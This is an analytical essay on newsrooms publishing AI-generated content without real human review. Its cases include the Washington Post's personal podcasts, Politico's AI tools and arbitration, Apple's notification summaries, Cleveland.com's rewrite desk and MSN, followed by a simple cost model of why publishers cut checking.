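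The Sun-Times said that the supplement had gone into the paper "without review from our editorial team", and with no indication that an outside company had produced it. The paper was therefore relying on King Features. King Features told the Sun-Times that it had a strict policy against creating content with AI and that the freelancer had used AI without disclosing it. In the statement as Tobitt quotes it, King Features did not mention anyone there looking up the books. It seems to have relied on Buscaglia, who had evidently relied on the software and called the list "a really bad error on my part".

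None of them claimed to have confirmed that the books were real. An editor with no knowledge of literature could have checked this in minutes using a library catalogue. A ban on AI is a poor substitute for that check, even when writers obey it, because it governs how they work but doesn't require anyone to examine the finished list.

The newspapers' reliance on King Features was understandable. Papers buy syndicated material partly to avoid repeating the work, and one competent check at King Features would have protected every paper that took the supplement. The arrangement works as long as that check takes place. The Sun-Times has since required licensed content to meet its own editorial standards and to carry a label identifying it as third-party material. The label should help readers, but the standards requirement doesn't specify who at the Sun-Times, if anyone, reads a supplement before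 it is printed. The Inquirer's editor, Gabriel Escobar, said only that the paper was looking for ways to improve its vetting of such supplements.

The Sports Illustrated case of November 2023 is less clear. Futurism found that several product reviews on the magazine's website were credited to people with false names and AI-generated portraits. One portrait, which appeared with a biography of the supposed reviewer, was for sale on a website that sells AI-generated portraits. The Arena Group, which published Sports Illustrated, replied that the reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce.

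Arena then said AdVon had assured it that people had written and edited all of the reviews, that AdVon ran software to detect plagiarism and AI text, and that the false names were meant to protect the writers' privacy. Two people told Futurism that AI had generated some of the content. Tobitt's account does not resolve the disagreement or mention any factual errors in the reviews.

Arena said that it continually monitored its partners and was in the middle of a review when the story broke, but it could only repeat its supplier's word that a person had written the articles. An Arena editor could have checked that claim by trying to telephone one of these authors with a routine query. Arena removed the articles and ended the partnership. The reviews had relied on the reputation of the magazine's own journalists, who said through their union that they were "horrified".

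An outlet that has proper checks for freelancers can still skip them. In 2025 Wired published an article by "Margaux Blanchard", which it later called an AI fabrication. First-time contributors to Wired should generally get a fact-check and a reading by a senior editor, but Wired admitted that this article had not properly gone through either.

### Cleveland.com's Express Desk

Cleveland.com, the website of Ohio's largest newspaper, the Plain Dealer, has a better review process than any of these. In January 2026 its editor, Chris Quinn, hired a specialist to run an AI "rewrite desk". Reporters gather the facts and send in their notes and quotations. The specialist has a chatbot turn these into a draft, reviews the draft, and returns it to the reporter for a final read.

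The reporter's own reading of the draft is probably the most valuable part of human review. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and still has a person check every one. Trattner's explanation is that checking takes little effort for whoever did the work. A reporter who wrote down a mayor's words an hour ago will probably notice if the draft has changed them, but CNET's editors couldn't check that way because they had no interview to remember.

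Quinn argues that the desk lets the paper do work it otherwise could not. The newsroom has shrunk from about 400 people in the late 1990s to 71, and it closed most of its outlying bureaus more than a decade ago. Quinn told The Washington Post that the desk was restoring some of the local coverage lost with those bureaus, mostly through short, simple stories from three suburban counties. He also argued that taking the writing away from reporters gives each of them the equivalent of an extra working day a week. One reporter, Hannah Drown, used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farmers and residents worried about a proposed land deal, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026).

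Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, acknowledged to Columbia Journalism Review that the chatbot makes things up and most often gets quotations wrong. She said no such error had reached publication, but the desk had been running for only about six weeks, and she could count only the errors that somebody had noticed.

One current or former employee told The Washington Post, on condition of anonymity, that the AI stories had minimal guardrails despite the paper's claims of thorough editing and fact-checking. Quinn denied this and said that a reporter and an editor reviewed every AI-drafted story. Accounts of the workload also seem to differ. Atassi said that reporters produced as many stories a week as before, while Quinn said that the reporters in the three counties now had to file four a day. In an eight-hour shift, that allows two hours to report, write and check each story. This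 is enough time to check a short story, but perhaps not when the reporting runs late.

The design is weakest when the reporter has done the least work. Some Express Desk stories begin with a press release that a reporter has only forwarded. The reporter has no notes or memory of an interview, so the final reading takes as much effort as it would for anyone else. Under Cleveland.com's rule in February, such stories carried the reporter's name alongside that of the "Advance Local Express Desk", named after the paper's parent company.

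At the start of September 2026, Cleveland.com published an Express Desk story under the byline of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter, about a county law director's departure. Durbin was on her honeymoon. She wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it" and that it did not draw on her past reporting, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*. Cleveland.com generally describes the desk's work as reviewed and edited by staff.

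Cleveland.com removed the name and added a note that it had appeared "in error". Quinn called it "a simple mistake, the result of a miscommunication between a couple of editors", quoted in Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer's AI department co-opted a staffer's byline* (2026), a journalism teacher's blog post that is very critical of him. His explanation is plausible. If two editors were discussing the story, someone may well have read it, and neither Durbin nor the blog pointed to a false statement in the text. Quinn had told The Washington Post in February that "humans are in control of every step of the process", and his explanation attributes this mistake to the editors.

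Still, the reporter's final reading was supposed to be one of the two checks on every story, and Durbin, the reporter named on this one, had not seen it. Another reporter may have read it, or the desk may skip that step for simple announcements. Either way, the system doesn't seem to have required approval from the reporter whose name was on the story. If it had, the story would have been held until Durbin got back, or until an editor noticed why it was stuck and removed her name.

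### Nine minutes an article

On October 8, 2026, Quartz, a business news site, published at least 52 articles under one writer's name. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, estimated the writer's output at about 20,000 words a day, on subjects including dog breeds, the stock market, cybersecurity and AI drug research. Most of the articles rewrote other outlets' reporting, and the writer appeared to be using AI heavily.

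If the writer worked an eight-hour day without a break, the time for each article was:

480 minutes ÷ 52 = 9.2 minutes

In those nine minutes the writer had to choose a subject, find a source, produce the text, check it and publish it. A 12-hour day would allow about 14 minutes. Nick Lichtenberg, a Fortune journalist who also drafts with AI and calls himself "a bit of a freak", once produced seven stories in a day, according to a Wall Street Journal profile republished by The Currency. Over an eight-hour day, that is about 69 minutes per story.

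Nine minutes may be enough to compare a rewritten article with its source. At 20,000 words a day, the articles average a little under 400 words, which takes perhaps two minutes to read. Someone who worked fast could catch a changed number or name, but would have no time to check whether the source was right or to telephone anyone. The range of subjects makes errors even harder to catch, because few people know enough to notice mistakes in articles about both drug research and dog breeds.

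Hobson (2026), in *Quartz after the obituary*, is rightly cautious about these numbers. AI-detection software classified two of the articles as entirely machine-written and another as mostly so, but such tools can't prove how anyone wrote an article, and the number of articles alone is weak evidence about their accuracy. Quartz may also have other people who check articles before they appear, though it would need several of them for 52 articles. Without them, any review must have been close to nominal.

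Quartz used to be more open about the risk. Futurism reported that in 2025, under a previous owner, Quartz ran AI-generated articles by the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom" with a disclaimer that it could not guarantee their accuracy. Hobson found few clues on the current site about which articles AI had produced.

Errors can survive even in short texts. The Daily Beast, an American news site, tried using AI to write "cheats", its 150-word news summaries. An error got through despite the site's guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*. An editor can read 150 words in under a minute, but checking them means reading the story they summarise.

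### What "reviewed" means on a label

A label stating that staff reviewed an article is much better evidence that the outlet thinks AI text needs a check than that a check took place. By using the label, the outlet also publicly accepts editorial responsibility, so a reader who finds a mistake can hold it accountable.

In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT's news service found that the websites of Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium were publishing articles under the names of journalists who did not exist. One of these names, "Claire De Wilde", appeared on just under half of Marie Claire Belgique's articles that year. The publisher, Ventures Media, replaced the false names and added a notice that the editorial team had "reviewed and edited" the AI-generated content. But one of its executives told VRT that the company was testing articles that were entirely AI-made and "have not been editorially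 reviewed". The editors could conceivably have read the articles after VRT called, but if they did not, the notice was false. Readers could not tell whether the editors had read them.

Sometimes an outlet admits that it didn't follow its own review rule. In May 2025, the Danish newspaper Politiken published an AI-generated fact box that got an author's prizes and books wrong. Politiken said in its correction that its procedures always require a person's approval, but that this time the control "was not carried out properly". Marie Claire Australia was less forthcoming in July 2026, when its article about the new *Odyssey* film included a chatbot's remark that its latest wording "feels a little tighter and more magazine-style". The publisher said that its team had edited and published the magazine's content as usual, and that the reporter had broken no AI policy. It seems very unlikely that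 anyone had read the finished paragraph.

Even an honest label leaves out most of what a reader would need. "Reviewed by staff" could describe a reporter comparing a draft with her own notes, or an editor glancing at the headline. It doesn't show whether the reviewer had the sources, knew the subject or could stop the article. CNET went further than most after the criticism and began giving the reviewing editor a shared byline, as MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected* reported. Naming the editor gives readers someone to ask and gives the editor a strong reason to take care. It also ties the editor's reputation to a process the editor may not have designed and a deadline that someone else set.

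A label would be more useful if it described the checking that was done, for instance by naming the person who compared every figure with the bank's published terms. An outlet could not truthfully put that label on an article it had only skimmed. CNET promised expert fact-checking for all 77 of its explainers, so the promise could not help a reader tell the 41 that CNET later corrected from the other 36.

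## How did AI podcasts, video and live summaries bypass the newsroom?

CNET's explainers were articles that an editor could open, change or hold back. But much of the AI audio, video and live text that media and technology companies released from 2024 onwards never reached an editor. Typically, a product team (the managers, designers and engineers who build a company's apps) created a feature that turned finished journalism or television into new audio, video or text and delivered it straight to the audience. Any publishing gate the newsroom had was part of its own publishing system, which the feature did not use.

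An AI summary can introduce mistakes even when it draws only on edited articles. The companies could fairly say that editors had already approved the source material. Chappell (2025), in *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, quotes Bailey Kattleman, the Washington Post's head of product and design, on the paper's AI podcast: "Everything is based on Washington Post journalism." Using edited articles does keep out some mistakes, such as a rumour that no reporter would have printed. But a language model can still attribute one senator's words to another when it writes the summary, and the editor who approved the article never sees the mistake.

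Some of these features would have been easy to check, and others impossible. A newsroom can hold a video for a day while somebody watches it, if every viewer will see the same one. An editor can read a running summary of a live debate before it is published, but that delays the summary. When software writes a text for one person at the press of a button, an editor has nothing to read beforehand.

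### The Washington Post's personal podcasts

The Washington Post released "Your Personal Podcast" in its mobile app on December 10, 2025. According to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*, the software chose about four top stories based on the listener's reading and listening history, and two synthetic hosts took turns summarising them, spending less than two minutes on each. Listeners could also choose the topics, hosts and length. Kattleman told NPR that one language model turned a story into a short script, a second checked the script for accuracy, and a synthetic voice read the assembled result. She did not mention a person taking part in any step between the article and the listener.

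Tani (2025), in *Washington Post's AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported for the news site Semafor that people inside the Post had found multiple errors within 48 hours. The errors included mispronunciations, misattributed or invented quotations, and scripts that presented a source's opinion as the paper's position. Karen Pensiero, the Post's head of standards, told staff that the errors were "frustrating for all of us". Another editor called it "truly astonishing that this was allowed to go forward at all" and wanted the Post to pull the tool.

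The Post had good reason to expect this. Three days after the release, *'Iterate through'* (Tani, 2025) described an internal review of the Post's three rounds of pre-release testing, in which between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed. Testers rated each script pass or fail, and those from the newsroom judged whether it was publishable.

The failure rates are not error rates, because the Post had told testers to fail a script when in doubt, and a script could presumably fail for its tone as well as for a false statement. The Post wanted the fullest possible list of problems. But even if half of the failures in the best round were overcautious, 34% of the scripts would have been unpublishable.

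The review's forecast is more damaging than the rates. The review concluded that further small changes to the prompts were "unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes without introducing more risk". In 2014, AP's editors could fix a faulty template rule without changing the others, but an instruction in a prompt can affect everything the model writes. For example, telling a model to attribute every opinion might stop the hosts from voicing a source's view as the paper's, but it might also lead the model to name a speaker where the article names nobody.

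The Post's product review team recommended releasing the tool even though testers had judged most of its scripts unfit. The team proposed to "iterate through the remaining issues" with the newsroom and to label the tool as a work in progress that could make errors. The failing grades did not delay the release. The testing was useful, but it was not human review, because a reviewer must be able to block scripts that fail.

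A Post spokesperson told Semafor that "this is how products get built and developed in the digital age". The spokesperson said that products go through stages from research to a beta, an unfinished version released for testing, and launch only if they succeed with customers. Any registered user of the app could play the podcast from the top section, and the Post planned to promote it with notifications, even though by the spokesperson's reasoning it had not launched.

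Kattleman told Digiday that the Post would measure success by how often listeners returned and how much they engaged. A podcast that misquotes people could do well on both measures, since few listeners know what those people said. However, the product team also included accuracy and attribution in an internal quality score.

There were respectable reasons to build the podcast, but they don't explain why the Post could not wait until more scripts passed. A senior product figure at a rival news organisation told Tani that users often ask for personalisation, and Yahoo released nearly the same product that week.

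Nor is it clear that personalisation ruled out an editor. Suppose the app has 20 stories available and builds each episode from four of them. The number of possible selections is:

(20 × 19 × 18 × 17) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 4,845

Nobody could listen to them all. But if the software writes one script for each story and then joins the scripts together, an editor could read all 20 in less than 40 minutes, at under two minutes each. If each of five pairs of hosts needs its own version, there would be 100 scripts, which would take a little over three hours. Kattleman's description suggests that the software does work story by story. If so, the Post could have reviewed the scripts, though this would have taken staff time and slowed publication. Her planned next step, letting listeners interrupt the hosts with questions, would make it impossible to read everything in advance.

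The Post kept the podcasts running after the protests, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry*. *Your Personal Podcast Delivers News to Younger Audiences* (McQuarrie, 2026) described the feature as available in June 2026, but it mostly repeats details from the launch and is weak evidence about the podcast's condition. The Post does not seem to have announced that it was withdrawing the podcasts or ending the beta.

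### Politico's live summaries and report builder

Journalists at Politico, a political news outlet owned by the German publisher Axel Springer, had negotiated limits on its use of AI. Their union, the PEN Guild, which represents about 250 of them, ratified its first contract in 2024. It requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. A separate clause, quoted in Techdirt's *Politico Management Insists "AI" Shouldn't Be Held To Any Sort Of Human*, covers AI that assists newsgathering, including the "collection, organization, recording or maintenance of information". Such use must meet Politico's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

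The same year, Politico published AI-generated live summaries of the Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate high on its home page. The union, the PEN Guild, alleged that one of them used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and misattributed political actions. Its national parent, NewsGuild, published the allegations in *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025).

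Accounts differ on how much control editors had. MediaPost's *AI Fail* says the summary tool, LETO, was subject to editorial control but so fast that editors could barely keep up. An arbitrator later found that the summaries had appeared without human editing. Both accounts can be true if editors were monitoring and correcting the summaries only after publication. The union said that Politico removed errors quietly instead of following its usual correction procedure.

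In March 2025 Politico released a second tool, the Capitol AI Report-Builder, to subscribers of its premium service, Politico Pro. A subscriber typed a request, and the tool wrote a report of about 500 words from Politico's archive, with a headline and citations to journalists' bylined work.

A staff member asked Politico's AI tool what two imaginary groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. Tani (2025), in *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says*, reproduces the answer, in which the basket weavers were campaigning on data privacy and the plumbers on tax-free tips. The paragraph on the basket weavers ended with a citation. The question was unfair in one way, since no paying subscriber would ask it, but a subscriber might well ask about a small, real association that Politico has never covered, and could easily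 mistake an invented position for a reported one.

Another report referred to "the potential overturning of Roe v. Wade", although the Supreme Court had overturned that abortion-rights decision in 2022. Politico itself had first reported that the ruling was coming. The tool probably drew on an article from before the ruling, which was accurate when an editor approved it. A news archive contains many such articles, so a report based on them can be false even if an editor approved every one.

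At the arbitration hearing in July 2025, Joe Schatz, Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, was asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles. Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*, relays Nieman Lab's account of the transcript. Schatz said no, because the information "does not reflect reality". But he argued that newsroom standards did not apply to the tool because it was "outside the newsroom", since product and engineering staff had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. The second reason is circular, because the lack of editorial review was what the union was complaining about.

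Politico's reading of the contract was more defensible. According to *AI in Court*, a pro-union article on the website of Boston DSA, a socialist group, Politico argued that the journalists' agreement did not cover tools from its technology and business side. The two sides also disputed what counted as newsgathering. Politico's leaders had compared the Report-Builder to a search engine for existing reporting, and newsgathering is arguably over once an article is in the archive. But the clause includes the "organization" of information. The live summaries are even harder to exclude because they recorded what politicians were saying as they spoke.

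Ventures Media made the same distinction in Belgium. Tobitt reports that the company's executive told VRT the unreviewed AI articles on its magazine sites were a test by "the tech team", separate from the editorial team. Readers saw the articles under the magazines' names and could not have known about the separation.

On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract with both tools. He found that Politico had given neither the required notice nor an opportunity to bargain, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). He also found that the live summaries had run "outside the normal content system", uncorrected, and that the Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review. He called some of that output "erroneous and even absurd", according to Techdirt's *Politico's Union Journalists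 Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" on speed but that, as Politico had used it, it could not yet match people for accuracy and accountability.

Most of this account comes from the side that won, but Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief did not dispute the findings in their statement to staff. In the statement, which Ponsford (2025) prints in full in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'*, they said they respected the decision and that Politico did "not plan on being left behind".

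In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and never to revive the live summaries, according to the NewsGuild union's announcement, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The contract had worked, but the agreement came 21 months after the first grievance and 14 months after the Report-Builder's release. The ruling also depends on contract clauses that many newsrooms lack. The Post kept its podcasts even though the union objected that they met "a different, lower standard" than articles did.

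### Amazon's recap of Fallout

Amazon's AI output was much easier to check than the Post's or Politico's. In November 2025, Prime Video began testing AI-generated video recaps in the United States to remind viewers of the story before they started a new season. The series included *Fallout*, which is set after a nuclear war.

Prime Video's AI recap of *Fallout* placed flashbacks from 2077 in the 1950s, according to the technology site Thurrott. The show's pre-war world looks like 1950s America, which may explain the mistake. The recap also misdescribed a key scene in the last episode by having the bounty hunter known as the Ghoul tell the heroine, Lucy, to "die or join him". In December, Advanced Television's *Prime Video scraps inaccurate Fallout AI recap* (2025) reported that Amazon had removed the video after viewers complained. Amazon also took down the recaps of the other series in the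 test.

Amazon made a single recap of a finished season, so neither speed nor personalisation ruled out human review. Anyone who had seen the season could have checked the recap in the time it took to play. Amazon may have had someone watch it who missed the errors, but a fan of the show would surely have caught the wrong date. Viewers who needed the recap had forgotten the plot, so they were poorly placed to correct it.

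### Apple's news alerts

Publishers had no way to review Apple's summaries of their news alerts before readers saw them. On the latest iPhones, an optional feature condensed groups of notifications into a line or two. In December 2024, its summary of BBC alerts included the words "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself.

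Willison (2024), a software developer, wrote on his blog that, as he understood it, a small language model on the phone itself wrote the summaries. If so, neither the BBC nor Apple could see the words before the phone's owner did. BBC editors had approved the original headlines but could not stop or change the shortened versions that appeared beside the BBC's logo. Ken Schwencke, the developer of Quakebot, caught the feature turning a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant into "Netanyahu arrested", a change that an editor comparing the two lines would notice at once.

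The BBC complained in December. Apple did not respond until January, when it promised an update to make clear that AI had written the summaries, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Critics said this was too little. The errors continued. Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines* reported that a summary of a Washington Post alert began "Pete Hegseth fired". Apple then suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

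Apple could switch off summaries for the whole category but could not hold back a single bad one. The BBC had worse options, since it could only complain to Apple or stop sending alerts, which would deprive its audience of the accurate ones. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature kept off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard that neither Apple nor any newsroom could meet. It would have been more reasonable to ask Apple to test the summaries on a large set of real alerts, publish the error rate, and let publishers opt out.

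### Synthetic presenters and news bulletins

A broadcaster can use a synthetic presenter and still keep human review. In October 2025 the British broadcaster Channel 4 used an AI-generated presenter in a documentary about AI and jobs, and revealed on screen that the presenter did not exist. Channel 4 said the film complied with its editorial guidelines, according to the trade publication IBC. A recorded documentary gives an editor time to check every word. The Australian Radio Network aired "Thy", an AI host modelled on an employee, in four-hour segments without telling listeners that the host was AI. Critics objected to the secrecy and to issues of representation, not to errors that an editor should have caught.

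News read by a human presenter has not necessarily been checked. One morning in December 2025, two Adelaide radio stations named a newspaper reporter in six bulletins as a man wanted for attacking police with a hammer. The reporter had written the original story, and his byline had apparently been mistaken for the suspect's name. Lee (2025), in *SCA's newsroom AI rollout hits its first major crisis*, notes that the stations' owner, Southern Cross Austereo, had recently cut newsroom jobs and brought in AI to help gather and draft bulletins. The company said that journalists still fact-checked, edited and read everything. AI may not have caused the mistake, since the company's preliminary finding was human error, though it had not ruled out that the AI system contributed.

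On February 13, 2026, the German public broadcaster ZDF aired an accurate report on American immigration raids. Two days later, its flagship evening news programme ran an updated version with two misleading clips, one AI-generated and the other showing an arrest in Florida in 2022, according to eNCA (2026). ZDF said its New York correspondent had taken video from the internet, and it recalled her.

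ZDF first blamed a "technical error" for the missing AI label, according to heise online's *ZDF*, which suggests that a label would have made the clip acceptable. But an invented scene is poor evidence of what real officers did, even with a label, and an AI label would not have applied to the 2022 clip, which was real footage with the wrong date. Somebody had to ask where each new clip came from, and editors may not have done so if they treated the second version as a report they had already approved.

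### Can a warning label do a reviewer's job?

The Post and Politico defended their tools by pointing out that they had told users the product was unfinished, and Apple at first offered a clearer label as its remedy. Some laws also require labels on AI content. How much a label protects people depends on what they can do after seeing it.

In its app, the Post advised listeners to "verify information" by checking the podcast against its source material. Someone listening while driving cannot do that. For other listeners, if each of the four articles takes four minutes to read, checking an eight-minute episode takes 16 minutes, and they no longer need the episode once they have read the articles. The podcast critic Nicholas Quah told NPR that the Post seemed to want to attract young people who "don't want to read anymore".

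The case for a label is stronger on a phone's lock screen, where one tap opens the original story. Silicon Republic reported that Apple planned to bring the summaries back in italics, with a beta warning and a way to turn them off for each app. Italics would show that the BBC had not written the words, which answers part of the BBC's complaint. But a person who glances at "Netanyahu arrested" and puts the phone away has still learned something false, and nothing in the summary gives them a reason to open the story.

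Another weakness of general warnings is that they apply equally to every item. A listener who knows that the podcast can make mistakes does not know which of today's four stories has the invented quotation. The listener must either distrust all four or ignore the warning, and most people will probably ignore it after a few episodes in which they notice nothing wrong.

Politico emphatically warned users that the Report-Builder was in beta, but POLITICO Pro promised "stakeholder-ready presentations on any policy topic, in minutes" on its sales page. A subscriber's clients or colleagues might see such a presentation without ever having seen the warning. It also makes little sense to sell a report as ready for stakeholders and expect the buyer to check it first.

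The beta defence has some merit. Some faults appear only when many people use a product, and Politico's product team corrected the Roe v. Wade error after the newsroom pointed it out. But a public beta makes most sense when developers need users to find problems they cannot find themselves, and the Post's testers had already found plenty. The Post could have limited the podcast to staff and to volunteers who agreed to report errors, then opened it to everyone when the standards editor was satisfied with the pass rate.

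## What does an organisation gain by cutting review?

The Washington Post released its AI podcasts after most of the test scripts had failed, so it knew that errors were likely. A publisher can accept that review catches mistakes and still decide that it costs too much. That decision depends largely on who bears the consequences of the mistakes that get through.

### When does checking pay?

In a simple model, reviewing an item pays the publisher when:

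p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the item contains a serious error, d is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, L is what the publisher itself loses when such an error is published, and c is the cost of the review.

Take an invented publisher. One article in 20 contains a serious error, so p is 5%. Reviewers catch 60% of these errors. Each one they miss costs the publisher $200, mostly in staff time and lost readers. Reviewing an article costs $10, or 15 minutes of an editor's time at $40 an hour. The return on each review is:

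0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6

The publisher is spending $10 to save $6, so it drops review. But readers lose money too, for example by choosing the wrong savings account. If each error does $1,000 of harm in total, including the publisher's $200, the return is:

0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $30

Review is now worth three times its cost, but the publisher that pays for it gets only $6 of the benefit. Review can therefore disappear even if everyone at the publisher is careful and honest.

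The model is crude. L is an average, but most errors probably cost a publisher nothing, while a rare one leads to a ruinous lawsuit. A small publisher that could not survive the lawsuit might sensibly review everything, even if review costs more than it saves on average. The model also assumes a single cost for review, although an editor can choose between a five-second look and an hour of phone calls.

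### Why the error rate falls when checking stops

A publisher can't observe p directly. It usually estimates p from the errors that somebody finds, and reviewers find most of them. At the invented publisher, reviewers find errors in 5% × 60% = 3% of articles. Suppose it ends review and relies on readers, who report one error in 20. Suppose also that the software gets worse and the true error rate doubles to 10%. The measured rate is now:

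10% × 5% = 0.5%

The measured error rate has fallen to a sixth of what it was, although the true rate has doubled. Errors used to reach readers in 2% of articles, because reviewers caught the rest, and now reach them in 10%, a fivefold increase.

If a manager uses the measured rate of 0.5% in the model, restoring review appears to return only 60 cents an article, so the decision to end it looks even better than before. At the true rate of 10%, the return is 0.1 × 0.6 × $200 = $12, which is more than the $10 cost. Review would now pay for itself even if the publisher cared only about its own losses, but the publisher's figures make it appear not to be worth the cost.

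Checking a random sample of published articles would expose most of this problem. It would still understate p, because the checkers also miss errors, and the publisher would need to plant some errors to learn how many they miss. But better figures may not change the decision if the publisher expects errors to do it little harm, as the Post presumably did with its podcasts.

### Saving wages at MSN

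Microsoft used to pay contractors to help run MSN, its news service, which mostly republishes other outlets' stories. In 2020 it told about 50 of them that their jobs would end by June 30. Six weeks later it cut dozens of full-time MSN staff, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft Cuts Staffers in Move Toward AI Editors*. A spokesperson presented the contractor cuts as routine, saying "We evaluate our business on a regular basis" (IPS News, *Microsoft lays off journalists to replace them with AI*, 2020).

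The contractors planned content, kept editorial calendars for partner websites and assigned stories to them, according to The Chronicle, a newspaper in Washington state. Checking facts was not their main job. Software was to take over the production work, which included spotting popular stories from dozens of partners, rewriting headlines and finding better photographs. One contractor said the work had been "semi-automated for a few months but now it's full speed ahead".

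Someone who picks a story and rewrites its headline has to look at it, so MSN had been getting a rough check from work it was already paying for. When software took over that work, the check disappeared too. The saving in wages would have been easy to calculate, but the value of the check had probably never appeared in a budget. The Seattle Times (2020) pointed out that it was easier for Microsoft to move to algorithms because MSN curated stories instead of producing them.

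In the same year, MSN ran a story about Jade Thirlwall, a singer in the group Little Mix, with a picture of the group's other mixed-race member. Thirlwall complained publicly. Human picture editors also make this mistake, so the error is weak evidence about the effects of the cuts.

In September 2023, after the former basketball player Brandon Hunter died, Microsoft's MSN carried an obituary headed "Brandon Hunter useless at 42". The text, quoted in Scientific American's *Don’t Blame AI. Plagiarism Is Turning Digital News into Hot Garbage*, described Hunter as the "56th general decide", apparently meaning the 56th overall pick in the draft. It reads as if a program had taken a real obituary and swapped the words for synonyms, so that "dead" became "useless". Microsoft's own software probably didn't write it, but MSN published it, and anyone who had read the headline beforehand would have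 stopped it.

That check would have been very cheap. If an editor costs $36 an hour, or one cent a second, a five-second look at a headline costs five cents. Suppose the editor catches every headline as bad as this one, and that each would cost Microsoft the same invented $200. Looking at every headline then pays as long as at least one in 4,000 is this bad:

$0.05 ÷ $200 = 1 in 4,000

Microsoft may have believed that such headlines were rarer than that, or that they would cost it less than $200. Hunter's family and friends, who had no contract with MSN to cancel, bore most of the harm.

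A report quoted by Nieman Lab attributes a wider decline to the 2020 cuts, in which MSN syndicated many sloppy articles on subjects such as Bigfoot and mermaids. This is plausible, but other things had changed since 2020, including how cheaply MSN's partners could produce bad articles. MSN deleted the articles after the reporters pointed them out, so it seems to have been relying on outsiders to find its errors, as the invented publisher does once it ends review.

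### Escaping blame at Facebook

Human review can expose an organisation to accusations of bias, a drawback that c doesn't include. Facebook employed a small team to run Trending, a list of popular news topics shown to users. In 2016 Gizmodo published claims by former members of the team that their colleagues had suppressed conservative news. On August 26, Facebook announced that an algorithm would choose the topics. It laid off the 26 people who had run the feature, 19 curators and seven copy editors, according to an article in The Atlantic quoted in Pixel Envy's *Facebook Trending Stories Are Now Guided Programmatically, Obviously*.

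Between that Sunday evening and early Monday, Trending promoted a story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Kelly had neither been fired nor endorsed Clinton. The article, on a site called Ending the Fed, got 200,000 likes.

Facebook still kept some human editors. Its announcement said they would weed out topics that were not about real news events, such as #lunch (Fortune, 2016). That rule may explain why nobody stopped the Kelly story. The firing of a famous presenter would be news if true, so a reviewer who checked only whether the topic was news could have let it through.

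The old team wrote a short description of each topic, while the new system automatically selected an article and excerpted it, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*. To describe the Kelly story, a curator would have had to open it and might have noticed that no major news outlet was reporting it. As at MSN, the check had happened as part of another task.

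The Atlantic saw the change as an attempt "to wriggle out of editorial responsibility". The timing fits that view, but Facebook said it had always meant to remove people from Trending, so the accusations may only have hastened an existing plan. If Facebook wanted to avoid blame, it largely failed, because accusations of bias gave way to ridicule over a false story and it had to apologise. Using an algorithm still leaves grounds for an accusation of bias because, as Fortune argued at the time, software that picks some items as newsworthy necessarily leaves others out.

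The Washington Post logged the trending topics every hour and found that false stories other than the Kelly one kept appearing, including one from a site that promotes hoaxes about the September 11 attacks, as Fortune (2016) reported in October. The curators may have promoted false stories too, and the Post has no matching log from their time, so it can't show how much worse Trending had become.

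### Cheap articles and search traffic

Red Ventures, CNET's owner when it published the faulty explainers, relied heavily on affiliate income. This is a fee that a bank or card company pays a website when a reader follows a link and signs up. Suppose an explainer on savings accounts brings 2,000 visitors a month from search engines, one in 200 opens an account, and the bank pays $50 for each:

2,000 ÷ 200 × $50 = $500 a month

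The explainer earns the same income if it gives the interest on a $10,000 deposit as $10,300 instead of $300, unless a reader notices the error. Few beginners will, so L is close to zero until an outsider exposes the mistake.

Red Ventures built the AI tool, and staff described being asked to use it to produce search-friendly articles, according to The Shortcut's *CNET used AI to write articles for a year and a half*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, complained that journalists had confused this drafting tool with one that only inserted numbers into stories about interest rates and share prices. The year and a half in the title may therefore exaggerate the problem by including use of the simpler, safer tool.

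The Shortcut called CNET's approach "farming money from its readership" and contrasted it with AP's use of automation for basic data. That seems harsh, since many free websites live on referral fees and CNET did assign an editor to each explainer. But the two businesses have different reasons to care about errors. AP sells its stories to news outlets, which can complain and cancel a contract, while CNET had already earned its fee from a reader who opened the wrong account.

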